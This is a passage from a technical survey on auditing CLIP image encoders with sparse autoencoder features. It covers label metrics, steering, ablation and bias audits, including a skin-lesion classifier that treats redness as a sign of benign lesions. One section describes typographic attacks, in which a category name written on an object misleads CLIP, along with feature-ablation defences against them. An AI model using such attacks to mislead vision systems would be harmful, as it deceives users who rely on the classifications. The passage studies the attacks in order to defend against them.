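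Their own labels, called *Linear Explanations*, are the weighted sums of concepts introduced earlier. The label for neuron 136, the snow-and-dogs neuron, begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To find the weights, they first use human labels or a SigLIP model to estimate how likely each image is to show each concept. A regression then selects promising concepts, and a search adds them one at a time, up to ten, as long as the predictions keep improving. They fit the sum on 70% of the images, choose settings on 10%, and test it on the remaining 20%.

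A single name works as a weighted sum with one term. Either kind of label gives a predicted activation $s(x)$ for each test image, and the score is its correlation with the true activation $a(x)$:

$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_x \frac{s(x)-\bar s}{\sigma_s}\cdot\frac{a(x)-\bar a}{\sigma_a}$$

The bars denote averages, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are standard deviations. The test for ImageNet classifiers used 10,000 random images, so it included the whole activation range.

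| Classifier | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Even the best of these correlations, 0.38, means the label accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the ResNet-50's true activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss changed. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02, on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the average activation and 1 is perfect.

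Whole-range correlation would correctly penalise the name "stethoscope" for the invented feature. If we treat activation as constant within each interval, "stethoscope" has a correlation of 0.28 with the feature, while "hospital" has 0.53. But adding the women in blue clothes to "hospital" as a second concept raises the correlation only to 0.56. An auditor who stopped as soon as new concepts brought little improvement would miss these women, the finding that matters most.

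### Why the predictor should not be the labeller

Oikarinen and Weng argue that different models should write the label and predict the activations. A label can score well and still mislead people if both models make the same mistake, or if the label works as a code that only one model can interpret. They used two different SigLIP models, which only partly separates the two jobs. They suspect that SigLIP's concepts did better than human labels partly because the two models interpret concepts in similar ways, although the advantage remained with a predictor from another family.

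Separation is even more important in an audit of CLIP. Suppose the predicting model is similar to CLIP and gives women in plain blue clothes a high probability of being in a hospital. Given the label "hospital", it would then predict the feature's weak activations correctly, and the bias the auditor is looking for would count as evidence that the label is right.

### Choosing between two similar images

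In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of an SAE feature and asked which of two new images activated the feature more. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of four datasets and two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using five image pairs per feature. The images in each pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, so the model could not rely on obvious differences.

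The explanation was either a sentence or a set of images. Some sets also included reconstructions, which show how an image changes when the researchers lower or raise the feature's activation and decode the result. For SigLIP 2, the encoder closer to CLIP, the model chose correctly this often:

| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence based on top-activating images | 59.8% | 71.1% |
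| Top-activating images | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Top-activating and least activating images | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 69.2% | 73.9% |

Choosing at random would give 50% accuracy. Assuming the model chose correctly whenever the sentences identified the answer and at random otherwise, they identified it for about 20% of the bird pairs and 42% of the ImageNet pairs. These figures may be too high, because the same model wrote the sentences and made the choices. Showing the model images that do not activate the feature helped much more than showing it reconstructions, which supports contrastive labelling. The reconstructions are also imperfect. When the researchers fed edited images back through the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

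In a smaller test with DINOv3, the researchers also measured the CLIP similarity between each sentence and the feature's images. This score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 for every kind of explanation, although the model's accuracy with the corresponding sets of images ranged from 63% to 73%. A label's CLIP similarity to the top images is therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test, at least for fine details of birds.

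This test can't show whether an explanation distinguishes strong activations from medium ones. In each pair, one image had to be above the feature's 85th percentile, and the other had to have less than 15% of the first image's activation. A medium image could be the more active one, but a pair with activations of 0.8 and 0.3 would not qualify.

### Predicting activations from captions

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) applied simulation to patches within images. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a vision-language model describe each square. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five of a feature's top ten images and wrote a label. It then used the label to predict the activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, of all squares in the other five top images and five random images.

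They repeated this for three kinds of SAE on three encoders (DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer and SigLIP) and three datasets, with up to 200 features each time. The correlation between predicted and true activations, averaged over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset, was 0.26 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, 0.08 for Top-K and 0.35 for a third design that picks features one at a time. When they shuffled the descriptions in one setting, the correlation fell to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the squares showed.

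The low scores are weaker evidence about SAEs in general than they seem. The L1 version had half of its 12,288 features active on each patch, and the Top-K version had a fifth active, although the patches' vectors had at most 768 numbers. Only the third design, with about 100 active features, was sparse in the usual sense, and it had the best average score. Poor descriptions of the squares could also have lowered every score.

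The random images included weak activations, and the top images contained some squares with medium activations, but the researchers did not sample images from the middle of the range. For the stethoscope feature, a sample of five top images and five random ones would include one from the middle only about 5% of the time. In roughly three out of four samples, all five top images would show stethoscopes, and the label "stethoscope" would usually have a correlation close to 1, compared with 0.28 over the whole dataset.

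The researchers also gave people the same task for two features, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. The 16 people whose answers they kept reached average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Most of them had named the concept correctly, so knowing the right name was not enough to predict how strongly each square would activate the feature.

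Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that common measures of interpretability, including simulation and the MonoSemanticity score, disagree. But they compute the MonoSemanticity score by dividing by the number of pairs, as the formula in the paper's first version did, instead of by the total weight. A feature that fires at full strength on 1% of images, all identical, would then score 0.0001 instead of 1. This probably explains why their sparsest SAEs had the lowest scores, and why the original coordinates of DINOv2 scored higher than SAE features. The disagreement between measures may be real, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

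### Matching features to human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start with images whose attributes people have already marked, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and look for the SAE features that match each attribute. This method doesn't use generated labels. Their SAEs use embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2.

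They count a feature as active on an image if its activation is above zero, and compare the active images with those that have the attribute. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{active images with the attribute}}{\text{active images}+\text{images with the attribute}}$$

An SAE may split one concept among several features, so the researchers also match attributes to groups of features. They choose the feature that fits the attribute best, set aside the images it covers, and look for another feature to cover the rest. They stop when the group's F1 score no longer improves. An image counts as a match if any feature in the group is active. This works when each feature covers some cases of the attribute, but less well when each represents only one part of it. For example, if the attribute is "striped belly", a group containing a stripe feature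 and a belly feature would also match every image of a striped wing.

A feature could still match an attribute by responding to something that merely accompanies it. The researchers therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on when the attribute was added and off when it was removed. Of the measures they tried, only the matching score and this paired test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on the paired test, so the researchers recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

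This evaluation includes weak activations but treats them exactly like strong ones. Klotz and colleagues do so deliberately, because they consider a feature that means different things at different strengths to be insufficiently separated. The cost is that the paired test can't register a change from a strong activation to a weak one, and the matching can't show which concept belongs to which interval. Repeating the matching with higher thresholds would solve the second problem. For the stethoscope feature, the F1 scores would be:

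| Images counted as active | "Stethoscope" | "Hospital" | "Woman in blue clothes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above zero | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Medium and strong | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Strong only | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0 |

The feature gets a different name at each threshold. Its association with women in blue clothes shows up only at the lowest threshold, and only if someone has thought to annotate them.

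## Do the recorded features affect what CLIP outputs?

A feature can have a clear name and pass every prediction test without affecting CLIP's output. For example, a feature on a patch token in the last layer of ViT-B/32 has no effect on the embedding, however strong its activation, because the model discards the patch tokens. To find out whether a feature matters, a researcher has to change its activation and measure the effect on the output, or estimate that effect.

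### Why a strong activation can have no effect

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. Dreyer and colleagues worked out what this implies for a feature on the final class token. Let $y$ be the similarity between an image embedding $x$ and a text $t$. If feature $j$ has activation $a_j$, and $v_j$ is its direction in the space shared with text, its contribution to $y$ is approximately

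$$R_j\approx a_j\,c_j\,\big[\cos(v_j,t)-y\,\cos(v_j,x)\big]$$

where $c_j$ is a positive factor that depends on the lengths of the vectors. The first term in the brackets measures how far the feature points towards the text. The second term is there because a feature that lengthens the embedding also dilutes everything else in it. Suppose that $y$ is 0.25 and the feature has a cosine of 0.10 with the text. If its cosine with the image embedding is 0.4, the brackets contain 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0, and even a high activation contributes nothing. If the cosine is 0.6, the result is −0.05, so the feature lowers the similarity to a text that it points towards.

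Raising a similarity may not change the classification either, because zero-shot classification depends only on the differences between the labels' similarities. A feature that adds 0.02 to the similarity with every label leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The effect of an activation also depends on the texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/16 with versions adapted to particular classification tasks using MaPLe, which adds a few trainable tokens to both encoders. The features' activations changed only slightly, and most of the improvement came from new links between existing features and the classes. Two models can therefore have nearly the same activations on an image and still classify it differently.

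The opposite mistake is to ignore units with low activations. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that even a negative activation can support a prediction. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights point away from "cat", a negative activation pushes the output towards "cat". Their method trains a linear map from a model's activations into CLIP's embedding space, matching each set of activations to both the image and the model's predicted label, even when that label is wrong. This links a unit's name to the output only by correlation, so they also scale units up and down to check the effect on the output.

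### Ablation, steering and attribution

Ablation and steering make the same kind of edit. The researcher takes a token's activation vector $x$ at one layer, moves it along the feature's direction $d_j$ until the feature's activation is $s$ instead of $f_j(x)$, and runs the rest of the model on the result:

$$x'=x+\big(s-f_j(x)\big)\,d_j$$

Ablation sets $s$ to zero, and steering sets it to any other value. The change in the output is the feature's effect. Both methods are reliable but slow, because each feature needs its own run. A single image may require thousands of runs, since each token has hundreds of active features.

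*Attribution* replaces all these runs with an estimate. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient of the output with respect to every feature, and multiplying it by the activation approximates the effect of ablation:

$$y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\;\approx\;a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The approximation assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, so it can fail if a later layer has a threshold or has already saturated. Redundancy is a problem for ablation too. If either of two features is enough to produce an output, removing one changes little, and a researcher who tests them separately may dismiss both.

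Dreyer and colleagues checked their attributions by ablation on 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. For each image, they ranked the features, set the top ten to zero one after another and recorded how fast the similarity to the class name fell. In ViT-L/14, the similarity fell fastest when they ranked features by activation times gradient. Ranking by activation alone did much worse. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, the results for the most active feature suggested that some strong activations contribute nothing to the output or work against it.

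The attributions also depended on the kind of image. Averaging them over 500 random images instead of images of the class made the ranking much less accurate. An auditor who wants to know what matters for photographs of nurses should therefore compute attributions on photographs of nurses.

Gradients are noisier in a transformer's earlier layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used attribution to select important features in every layer of CLIP. They set all other features to their median activations and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained, averaged over different numbers of selected features. With ordinary gradients, 52% remained. After a correction for noise, 82% remained, compared with 27% for randomly chosen features and 32% for neurons selected with the same correction. The result supports using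 SAE features to explain CLIP's output, but uncorrected attributions can miss features that matter.

### How far can a feature push the output?

Joseph and colleagues used steering to measure how much control individual features have over CLIP ViT-B/32. They turned the similarities between an image and 5,000 words into probabilities, set one feature to a fixed value on all patches and computed the probabilities again. A feature's *steerability* is the squared change in probability, added up over all words $v$ and averaged over the images $\mathcal I$:

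$$S_f=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

$P_i$ and $\tilde P_i$ are the probabilities before and after steering. If the original probabilities are spread thinly and steering divides all the probability equally among $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores 1.

They tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in an SAE for layer 11, near the end of the network. Of these, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single concept. One feature moved it to "dragon". Another spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". A third moved it towards "sand", "desert" and "beach" but never concentrated it on one word, perhaps because the vocabulary lacked the right one. Many features had almost no effect, or spread the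 probability over hundreds or thousands of words.

The threshold of 0.10 is fairly easy to reach. A feature can reach it by moving probability evenly to ten words, or by giving one word 32% and spreading the rest over many others. Lost probability also counts, so if CLIP gave an image's best word 32% before steering, a feature that only destroyed this prediction would score about 0.10. The score does not depend on how the words are related, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes "dog" and "puppy".

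Steering features reached far more of the vocabulary than steering neurons did. Steering a sample of a quarter of the features (about 12,000) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%), while steering a quarter of the layer's 768 neurons (192) reached about 50 (1%). That is one word for every 22 features and one for every four neurons. Similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable, so the advantage comes from the number of features. Having more features to choose from is still useful to someone who wants to control the model, because one is more likely to fit the purpose.

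### What does an activation of 150 mean?

In these tests, Joseph and colleagues set every feature to 150 because higher values changed nothing further. This plateau is expected, because CLIP normalises its activations before comparing an image with texts. Suppose a token's vector has length 28 and is at right angles to the feature's direction. With the feature at 1, the cosine between the new vector and the feature's direction is 0.04. At 15 it is 0.47, and at 150 it is 0.98. By then, hardly anything of the original image is left, and raising the feature further can't change the vector's direction much.

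Evidence from real images suggests that activations rarely come near 150. In an SAE that Dreyer and colleagues trained on skin images, one influential feature's activations averaged 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.65. For general images, they counted a feature as strongly active if its activations averaged more than 3 on its top 20 images. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, one Matryoshka SAE produced activations above 15 only 21 times on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The researchers had scaled this SAE's input embeddings to an average length of about 28, the length in the example above.

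These numbers are not directly comparable, because every SAE has its own scale. Ro and colleagues reported an average of 83 for one group of features in ViT-B/16 on outlier tokens, the patches with unusually large activation vectors. For the SAE that Joseph and colleagues steered, the best hint about scale is that their method for finding features that respond to written text selects those whose average activation rises by more than 1 when text is added to an image. A value of 150 is therefore probably at least ten times as high as most features ever reach on an ordinary patch, but confirming this would require each feature's activation range.

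If so, steering to 150 mostly identifies the words that a feature's direction points to when it is nearly alone, so it is more a way to name features than to measure what they do in a photograph. The 1,322 steerable features could dominate CLIP's output, but they may never do so in practice. The other 89% may still be important. For example, a feature that makes "wolf" slightly more likely than "husky" at an activation of 3 could decide many classifications, even if it spreads probability over a hundred animals at 150.

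The Matryoshka study also raised a "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 on a photograph of an Irish police car, then searched for similar images. The original photograph remained the closest match, but a German police car replaced a British one in second place. This change makes sense, though an activation of 20 is very rare in that SAE.

Setting each feature to values from its own activation intervals would be more informative for an audit. If raising a feature from zero to a typical weak activation changes CLIP's answer, the weak interval matters for behaviour. If the answer changes only at the highest recorded activations, an odd association in the weak interval is probably harmless, at least for that task.

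### Which parts of an image cause a feature to fire?

Ablation and steering measure how a feature influences CLIP's output. Researchers can also trace an activation back to what caused it in the image. The cause may lie outside the patch where the feature is most active, because attention moves information between patches.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose a method called CaFE to find the cause. It works as follows:

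1. Choose a feature and the token where its activation is highest.
2. Treat this activation as the output to be explained.
3. Pass relevance scores backwards through the SAE's encoder and all earlier layers of CLIP, dividing them up at each step, including the attention steps.
4. Add up the scores that arrive at each patch of the original image. The patches with high scores form the feature's *effective receptive field*.

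The two maps can differ a lot. In one image, a "despair" feature in ViT-L/14 was most active on a patch of background floor, while its effective receptive field was on some spilled pills. According to Han and colleagues, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. Similarly, a "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

To test CaFE, the researchers started from a blank image and added patches of the original, beginning with those CaFE ranked highest. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when they added the most active patches first. Even features that fire on the object they represent recovered modestly faster. However, a few patches on a blank background are unlike the images CLIP was trained on, so it would be worth repeating the test by removing the pills or the frown from an otherwise intact photograph.

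They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that fired away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 22%). Ro and colleagues had classified a similar share of the features in a ViT-L/14, 15%, as image-wide, but they used an automatic test with different criteria.

CaFE explains one activation at a time, and the published examples are peak activations. An auditor could also apply it to medium and weak activations of the same feature. If a stethoscope causes the strong activations and a woman's blue clothes cause the weak ones, the maps should show it. They would not show whether the activation affects CLIP's output, so an auditor needs to trace each activation both back to the image and forward to the output.

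### Steering named features on CelebA

The simplest behavioural audits start with a suspicion about which features affect a model's output. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* examines a gender classifier, a single layer trained on CLIP embeddings of CelebA celebrity photographs, with an F1 score of about 99%. The researchers compared its predictions with the activations of six named features from a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained at several levels of sparsity at once. "Bearded" was associated with male predictions, "blondes" with female ones and "glasses" weakly with male ones. The other three features, for black, ginger and hair, showed no clear association.

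Then they raised the three associated features on one photograph of a woman and one of a man, converted the results back into CLIP embeddings and ran the classifier again. The predictions moved in the expected directions. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because nothing else about either photograph had changed.

But two photographs are very few, and using a beard to recognise a man is hardly a bias. The audit also depended on named features, and only 140 of the SAE's 6,144 features had passed the researchers' naming checks. The researchers chose six concepts that one might suspect in advance, so this analysis would not have found the classifier relying on one of the thousands of unnamed features.

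### Suppressing a known cue

Joseph and colleagues also studied blond hair and gender in CelebA, but they removed the cue and counted the errors. A second dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell water birds from land birds when the background may be misleading.

In both cases, the researchers knew the cue beforehand and had labels for it. They divided the training images into those with the cue and those without, and selected every feature whose average activation was higher by at least $\tau$ in the images with the cue:

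$$\mathbb E[f_j\mid\text{cue}]>\mathbb E[f_j\mid\text{no cue}]+\tau$$

They set the selected features to zero in one layer at a time and tried many values of $\tau$ on validation images. Under a strict rule, the change had to improve overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue where CLIP does worst. A relaxed rule gave priority to the worst group and allowed accuracy in other groups to drop by up to four percentage points. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images for the best layer.

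| Set to zero | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Random features (relaxed rule) | 78.9% | 22.6% |
| Neurons for the cue (relaxed rule) | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Features for the cue (strict rule) | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Features for the cue (relaxed rule) | 86.7% | 36.6% |

The gains under the strict rule are probably real but small. The published CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, so the increase from 77.8% to 81.1% is six images. This was also the best result from 58 combinations of layer and SAE. But random features, tried just as many times, gained at most two images, and suppressing the cue's features helped in every layer.

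The relaxed rule gained 16 images on CelebA, and overall accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.7%. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, but CLIP still misclassified almost two thirds of the worst group, whereas guessing would misclassify half. Either much of the information about the background lies outside the selected features, or later layers can recover it from what remains. On Waterbirds, removing neurons had no effect in any layer, perhaps because no selection of neurons satisfied the rule.

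The most effective layers also differed. Under the strict rule, they were layers 7 and 8 for blond hair and layer 2 for backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues like backgrounds are easier to separate early, before the model mixes them with other information. Under the relaxed rule, the best layer for backgrounds was again earlier, at layer 5 compared with layer 9 for blond hair.

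Kim and colleagues used much less data to find the feature to remove. They chose seven ImageNet classes with cues reported in earlier work, such as graffiti on freight cars, and traced the important features in one image per class. They then scored how well the model distinguished real members of the class from images with only the cue, where 0.5 is chance. Ablating the cue's feature raised this score from 0.854 to 0.904 and barely changed ImageNet accuracy. The model was an ordinary vision transformer, not CLIP, and the researchers again knew which cue to expect.

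### From neurons that read to a defence

Misleading text has been studied the longest. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP's neurons respond to written words and that this response also affects its behaviour. In a *typographic attack*, someone writes the name of another category on an object so that CLIP may choose that category, such as classifying a photograph of something else as a tiger because "tiger" is written across it.

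Joseph and colleagues summarise several defences that followed. In 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a transformation of CLIP's output to separate written words from visual content. PAINT, from the same year, retrains CLIP on synthetic attacks and averages the new weights with the old ones. Defense-Prefix, from 2023, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a trained token before each class name. None of these methods requires knowing which units in the image encoder respond to written text.

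The defence that Joseph and colleagues developed in 2025 does go back to individual units. They added misleading words to every image in a set of 100 ImageNet classes and looked for features in the last layer that were more active, by at least 1 on average, on the altered images than on the originals. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with one already on the list. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, so this step mostly adds genuinely related features. The final list had 495 features, about 1% of the SAE. Setting them all to zero gave these accuracies on three collections of attacked images:

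| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT's images | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features worked about as well as the best earlier defence, and combining the two worked best on the third collection. This is good evidence that the features encode the text that misleads CLIP. But CLIP still misclassified more than a quarter of the images in RTA-100. Working out how many of these errors the text caused would require CLIP's accuracy on the same images without added text.

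Without these features, accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 points, but classifying ImageNet photographs seldom requires reading. The model may do much worse on shop signs, posters or scanned documents, where the user cares about the text.

The research from the 2021 neurons to the 2025 defence is the clearest case in which people found a weakness by looking inside CLIP, and could then exploit and partly repair it. But the weakness was well known by 2025. Joseph and colleagues found their features by comparing images with and without text, so they did not have to recognise an unexpected pattern among unlabelled features.

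### Searching for cues that nobody has listed

Dreyer and colleagues came closer to an open-ended audit. They trained Top-K SAEs with 30,000 features on the final class token of several CLIP models and searched ViT-B/16 for features that contribute to a classification more than they should. The search used a fifth of ImageNet's training images:

1. For each class, compute how much each feature contributes to the similarity between the class name and images that really show the class. Record the mean and standard deviation.
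2. Find images of other things that score nearly as high for this class name as its own images do, or higher.
3. Flag every feature whose contribution on these images is more than three standard deviations above its mean from step 1.
4. Look at the images on which a flagged feature is strongly active and decide what went wrong.

Nobody had to specify a cue in advance, but step 4, in which people decided which flags represented real failures, is essential. Even in a normal distribution, about one value in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, so with thousands of features and 1,000 classes, some flags will occur by chance.

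They sorted the failures into four kinds. To see whether better wording would help, they compared short class names with longer descriptions in templates such as "an image of a …". The last column shows the change in the probability that CLIP ranks a real image of the class above one of the misleading images.

| Cause | Cases | Change with better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.15 |
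| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.06 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.12 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.01 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the class names. If CLIP gives a photograph of a construction site a high score for "crane", the problem is the ambiguous label, not the image encoder, and a clearer label largely solves it. An auditor of the encoder most wants to find spurious correlations, and rewording the class names did not help with those at all.

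The test set also contains 50 spurious cues that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, and Dreyer and colleagues do not make clear whether the 57 include them. If they do, the search discovered only seven new ones. The 21 cases of text are more convincing as discoveries because the search was not set up to look for writing.

The method finds only cues that raise the score for a class name on the list. With ImageNet's classes, it could reveal that graffiti counts towards "freight car", but not that a face counts towards "criminal", unless the auditor adds that label. It also needs some images that trigger the mistake.

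In a second search, the researchers looked for features that did not match any of the thousands of class names in ImageNet-21k. They found features for clip art, computer-game graphics, watermarks, car logos and US states. They used high activation as a stand-in for influence, so the search shows that CLIP encodes these things but not that they affect its outputs. Their finding that more influential features tend to be easier to interpret has the same limitation, because it rests on a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly a feature is activated and how similar its top images are.

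### The skin lesion case

The audit of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for images of skin lesions, provides the most direct evidence of harm. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions. They used 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions, then ranked SAE features by how much each contributed to the classifier's output.

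Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background. On average, they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output. The researchers recognised the redness cue from the images for these highly ranked features, without having chosen it in advance.

They then tested it by changing the images themselves, doubling the red channel up to its maximum:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy with more red |
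|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The classifier missed about 20 more of every hundred melanomas, but the average of the two accuracies fell only from 74% to 71%, so reporting only the average would have hidden the problem. This test is stronger than an ablation because it does not depend on the SAE being right. Its weakness is that it reddens the lesion as well as the background. Redness in the lesion can be a legitimate medical sign, so the test shows that the classifier relies on red, but not that it relies only on red in the background.

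The fault lies partly outside CLIP. An encoder for skin images should represent colour, and the classifier learned to treat red as reassuring because of the images the researchers trained it on.

To correct this, they compared images from two activation intervals of one of the red features. Among images without melanoma, they subtracted the average embedding of those with activations below 1.0 from the average of those above 2.5. The result is a direction for redness, $u_{\text{red}}$. They trained a new classifier on embeddings that they had shifted by random amounts along this direction:

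$$x'=x+0.5\,(p-0.5)\,u_{\text{red}},\qquad p\text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

Because the amount of red no longer helped to predict the diagnosis, the classifier relied on it less. Doubling the red channel lowered its accuracy on melanoma by 5 points instead of 21.

The correction isolates redness only if the images in the two intervals differ in little else. If the reddest images mostly came from one clinic or one type of camera, $u_{\text{red}}$ would include those differences, and the new classifier would learn to ignore them as well as the colour. Labelling a sample of images from each interval for other features as well as redness would show what else the direction contains.

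## What can an audit of unlabelled features rule out?

The audit of WhyLesion-CLIP found that a classifier relied on red, and the researchers could confirm this by making the images redder. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Its meaning depends on whether the auditor looked for one named concept, such as a watermark, or searched all the features for anything suspicious.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw this distinction between known and unknown concepts for SAEs in general. A concept is *known* if the researcher can specify it before starting, and *unknown* if it is the answer the researcher is looking for, even if it turns out to be familiar. For example, watermarks are a known concept when a researcher tests whether a layer encodes them, but a researcher who wants to find out what raises the score for "nurse" is looking for unknown concepts.

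### Checking for a named concept

The usual tool for a known concept is a *linear probe*. The auditor collects images with and without the concept, records a layer's activation vector $x$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{concept}\mid x)\approx\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probe uses the whole layer, so the concept does not need a neuron or feature of its own. Suppose the probe is right on 50% of 1,000 new images, half of which show the concept. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the auditor can say that this probe's true accuracy is at most about 53%. That is a real limit, but it covers only one layer, one kind of image and information that a linear formula can extract from the available training examples.

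What an audit can rule out also depends on which tokens the auditor uses. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes concept detectors trained on labelled images for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that accepts pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the detectors' F1 score was 0.57 with the class token, 0.67 with the average over tokens and 0.83 with only the most strongly activated tokens.

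SAE features are generally worse than probes at detecting known concepts. In language models, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no real advantage for probes trained on SAE features over good ordinary probes, and the features performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data. For CLIP, Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with probes on annotated birds and COCO objects. Every kind of SAE scored well below the probes, even when up to three features could represent each concept. Because chance matches become more common as the dictionary grows, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

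*ConceptScope* (2025) reports a better result, with SAE features detecting annotated visual attributes at an F1 score of 0.72, higher than the baselines it tested. But if precision and recall are equal, a detector with that score misses 28% of the images that show the attribute, which is too many for a negative result to be reassuring.

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already thought of. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions a feature that fires on dental imagery, a concept few auditors would have thought to check for.

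### How much can twenty images exclude?

An open search has to cover every feature, and each SAE in *Prisma* has 49,152. With 10 activation intervals per feature and 20 images per interval, one layer requires about 9.8 million image judgements, and all twelve layers about 118 million. At five seconds per image, a person working full time would need about seven years to judge one layer.

Even this would exclude very little. If a fraction $p$ of the images in an interval show a concept, the chance that $n$ random images all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. After seeing none, the auditor can exclude, with 95% confidence, only shares above

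$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 images, this is 14%. Smaller limits quickly become unaffordable:

| Images per interval | Largest share still possible | Judgements for one layer | Judgements for twelve layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 9.8 million | 118 million |
| 59 | 5% | 29 million | 348 million |
| 299 | 1% | 147 million | 1.8 billion |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.5 billion | 18 billion |

These limits apply to one interval at a time. A layer has 491,520 intervals, and to be 95% confident that a concept's share is below 1% in all of them at once, the auditor would need about 1,600 images from each. Labelling errors would also almost always prevent the auditor from finding zero examples of a concept, even when it is absent. At the 13% error rate that an earlier study measured among paid online workers, about 39 of 299 images without the concept would be wrongly labelled as containing it.

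An auditor mainly wants to know where a concept is unusually common. Complete absence is rarely the right thing to test, because a common concept will turn up in most intervals of most features. Twenty images from an interval are enough to detect a large difference. In the invented stethoscope feature, women in plain blue clothes made up 30% of the weak interval and 2% of the images at zero, so about six of 20 images from the weak interval would show them. Telling a share of 4% from a usual 2% would take several hundred images.

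### What automatic labelling saves

Automatic labelling saves the most work when a model describes images instead of features, because the auditor can reuse one description of each image in the probing dataset for every feature in every layer. A million images need a million descriptions instead of 118 million judgements. The auditor can also calculate concept shares from all the images in an interval, which removes the sampling error for that dataset.

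Using more images does not reduce the model's own errors. If its descriptions never include the colour of clothes, the women in blue will be missing from the results for all 590,000 features. Chiaburu and colleagues, who labelled features from written descriptions of image patches, acknowledge that such descriptions lose visual information and that errors build up from step to step. Most of the common words in their labels were generic.

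The comparison with people is encouraging but small. Across 14 images, the model's scores for predicting activations correlated with people's scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The feature did not activate on six other images, and the model recognised this in four of them. Ruling out a concept depends on getting such cases right, and four out of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%.

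Dreyer and colleagues also warn that the CLIP model they used for labelling may have spurious correlations of its own.

### What never reaches the auditor

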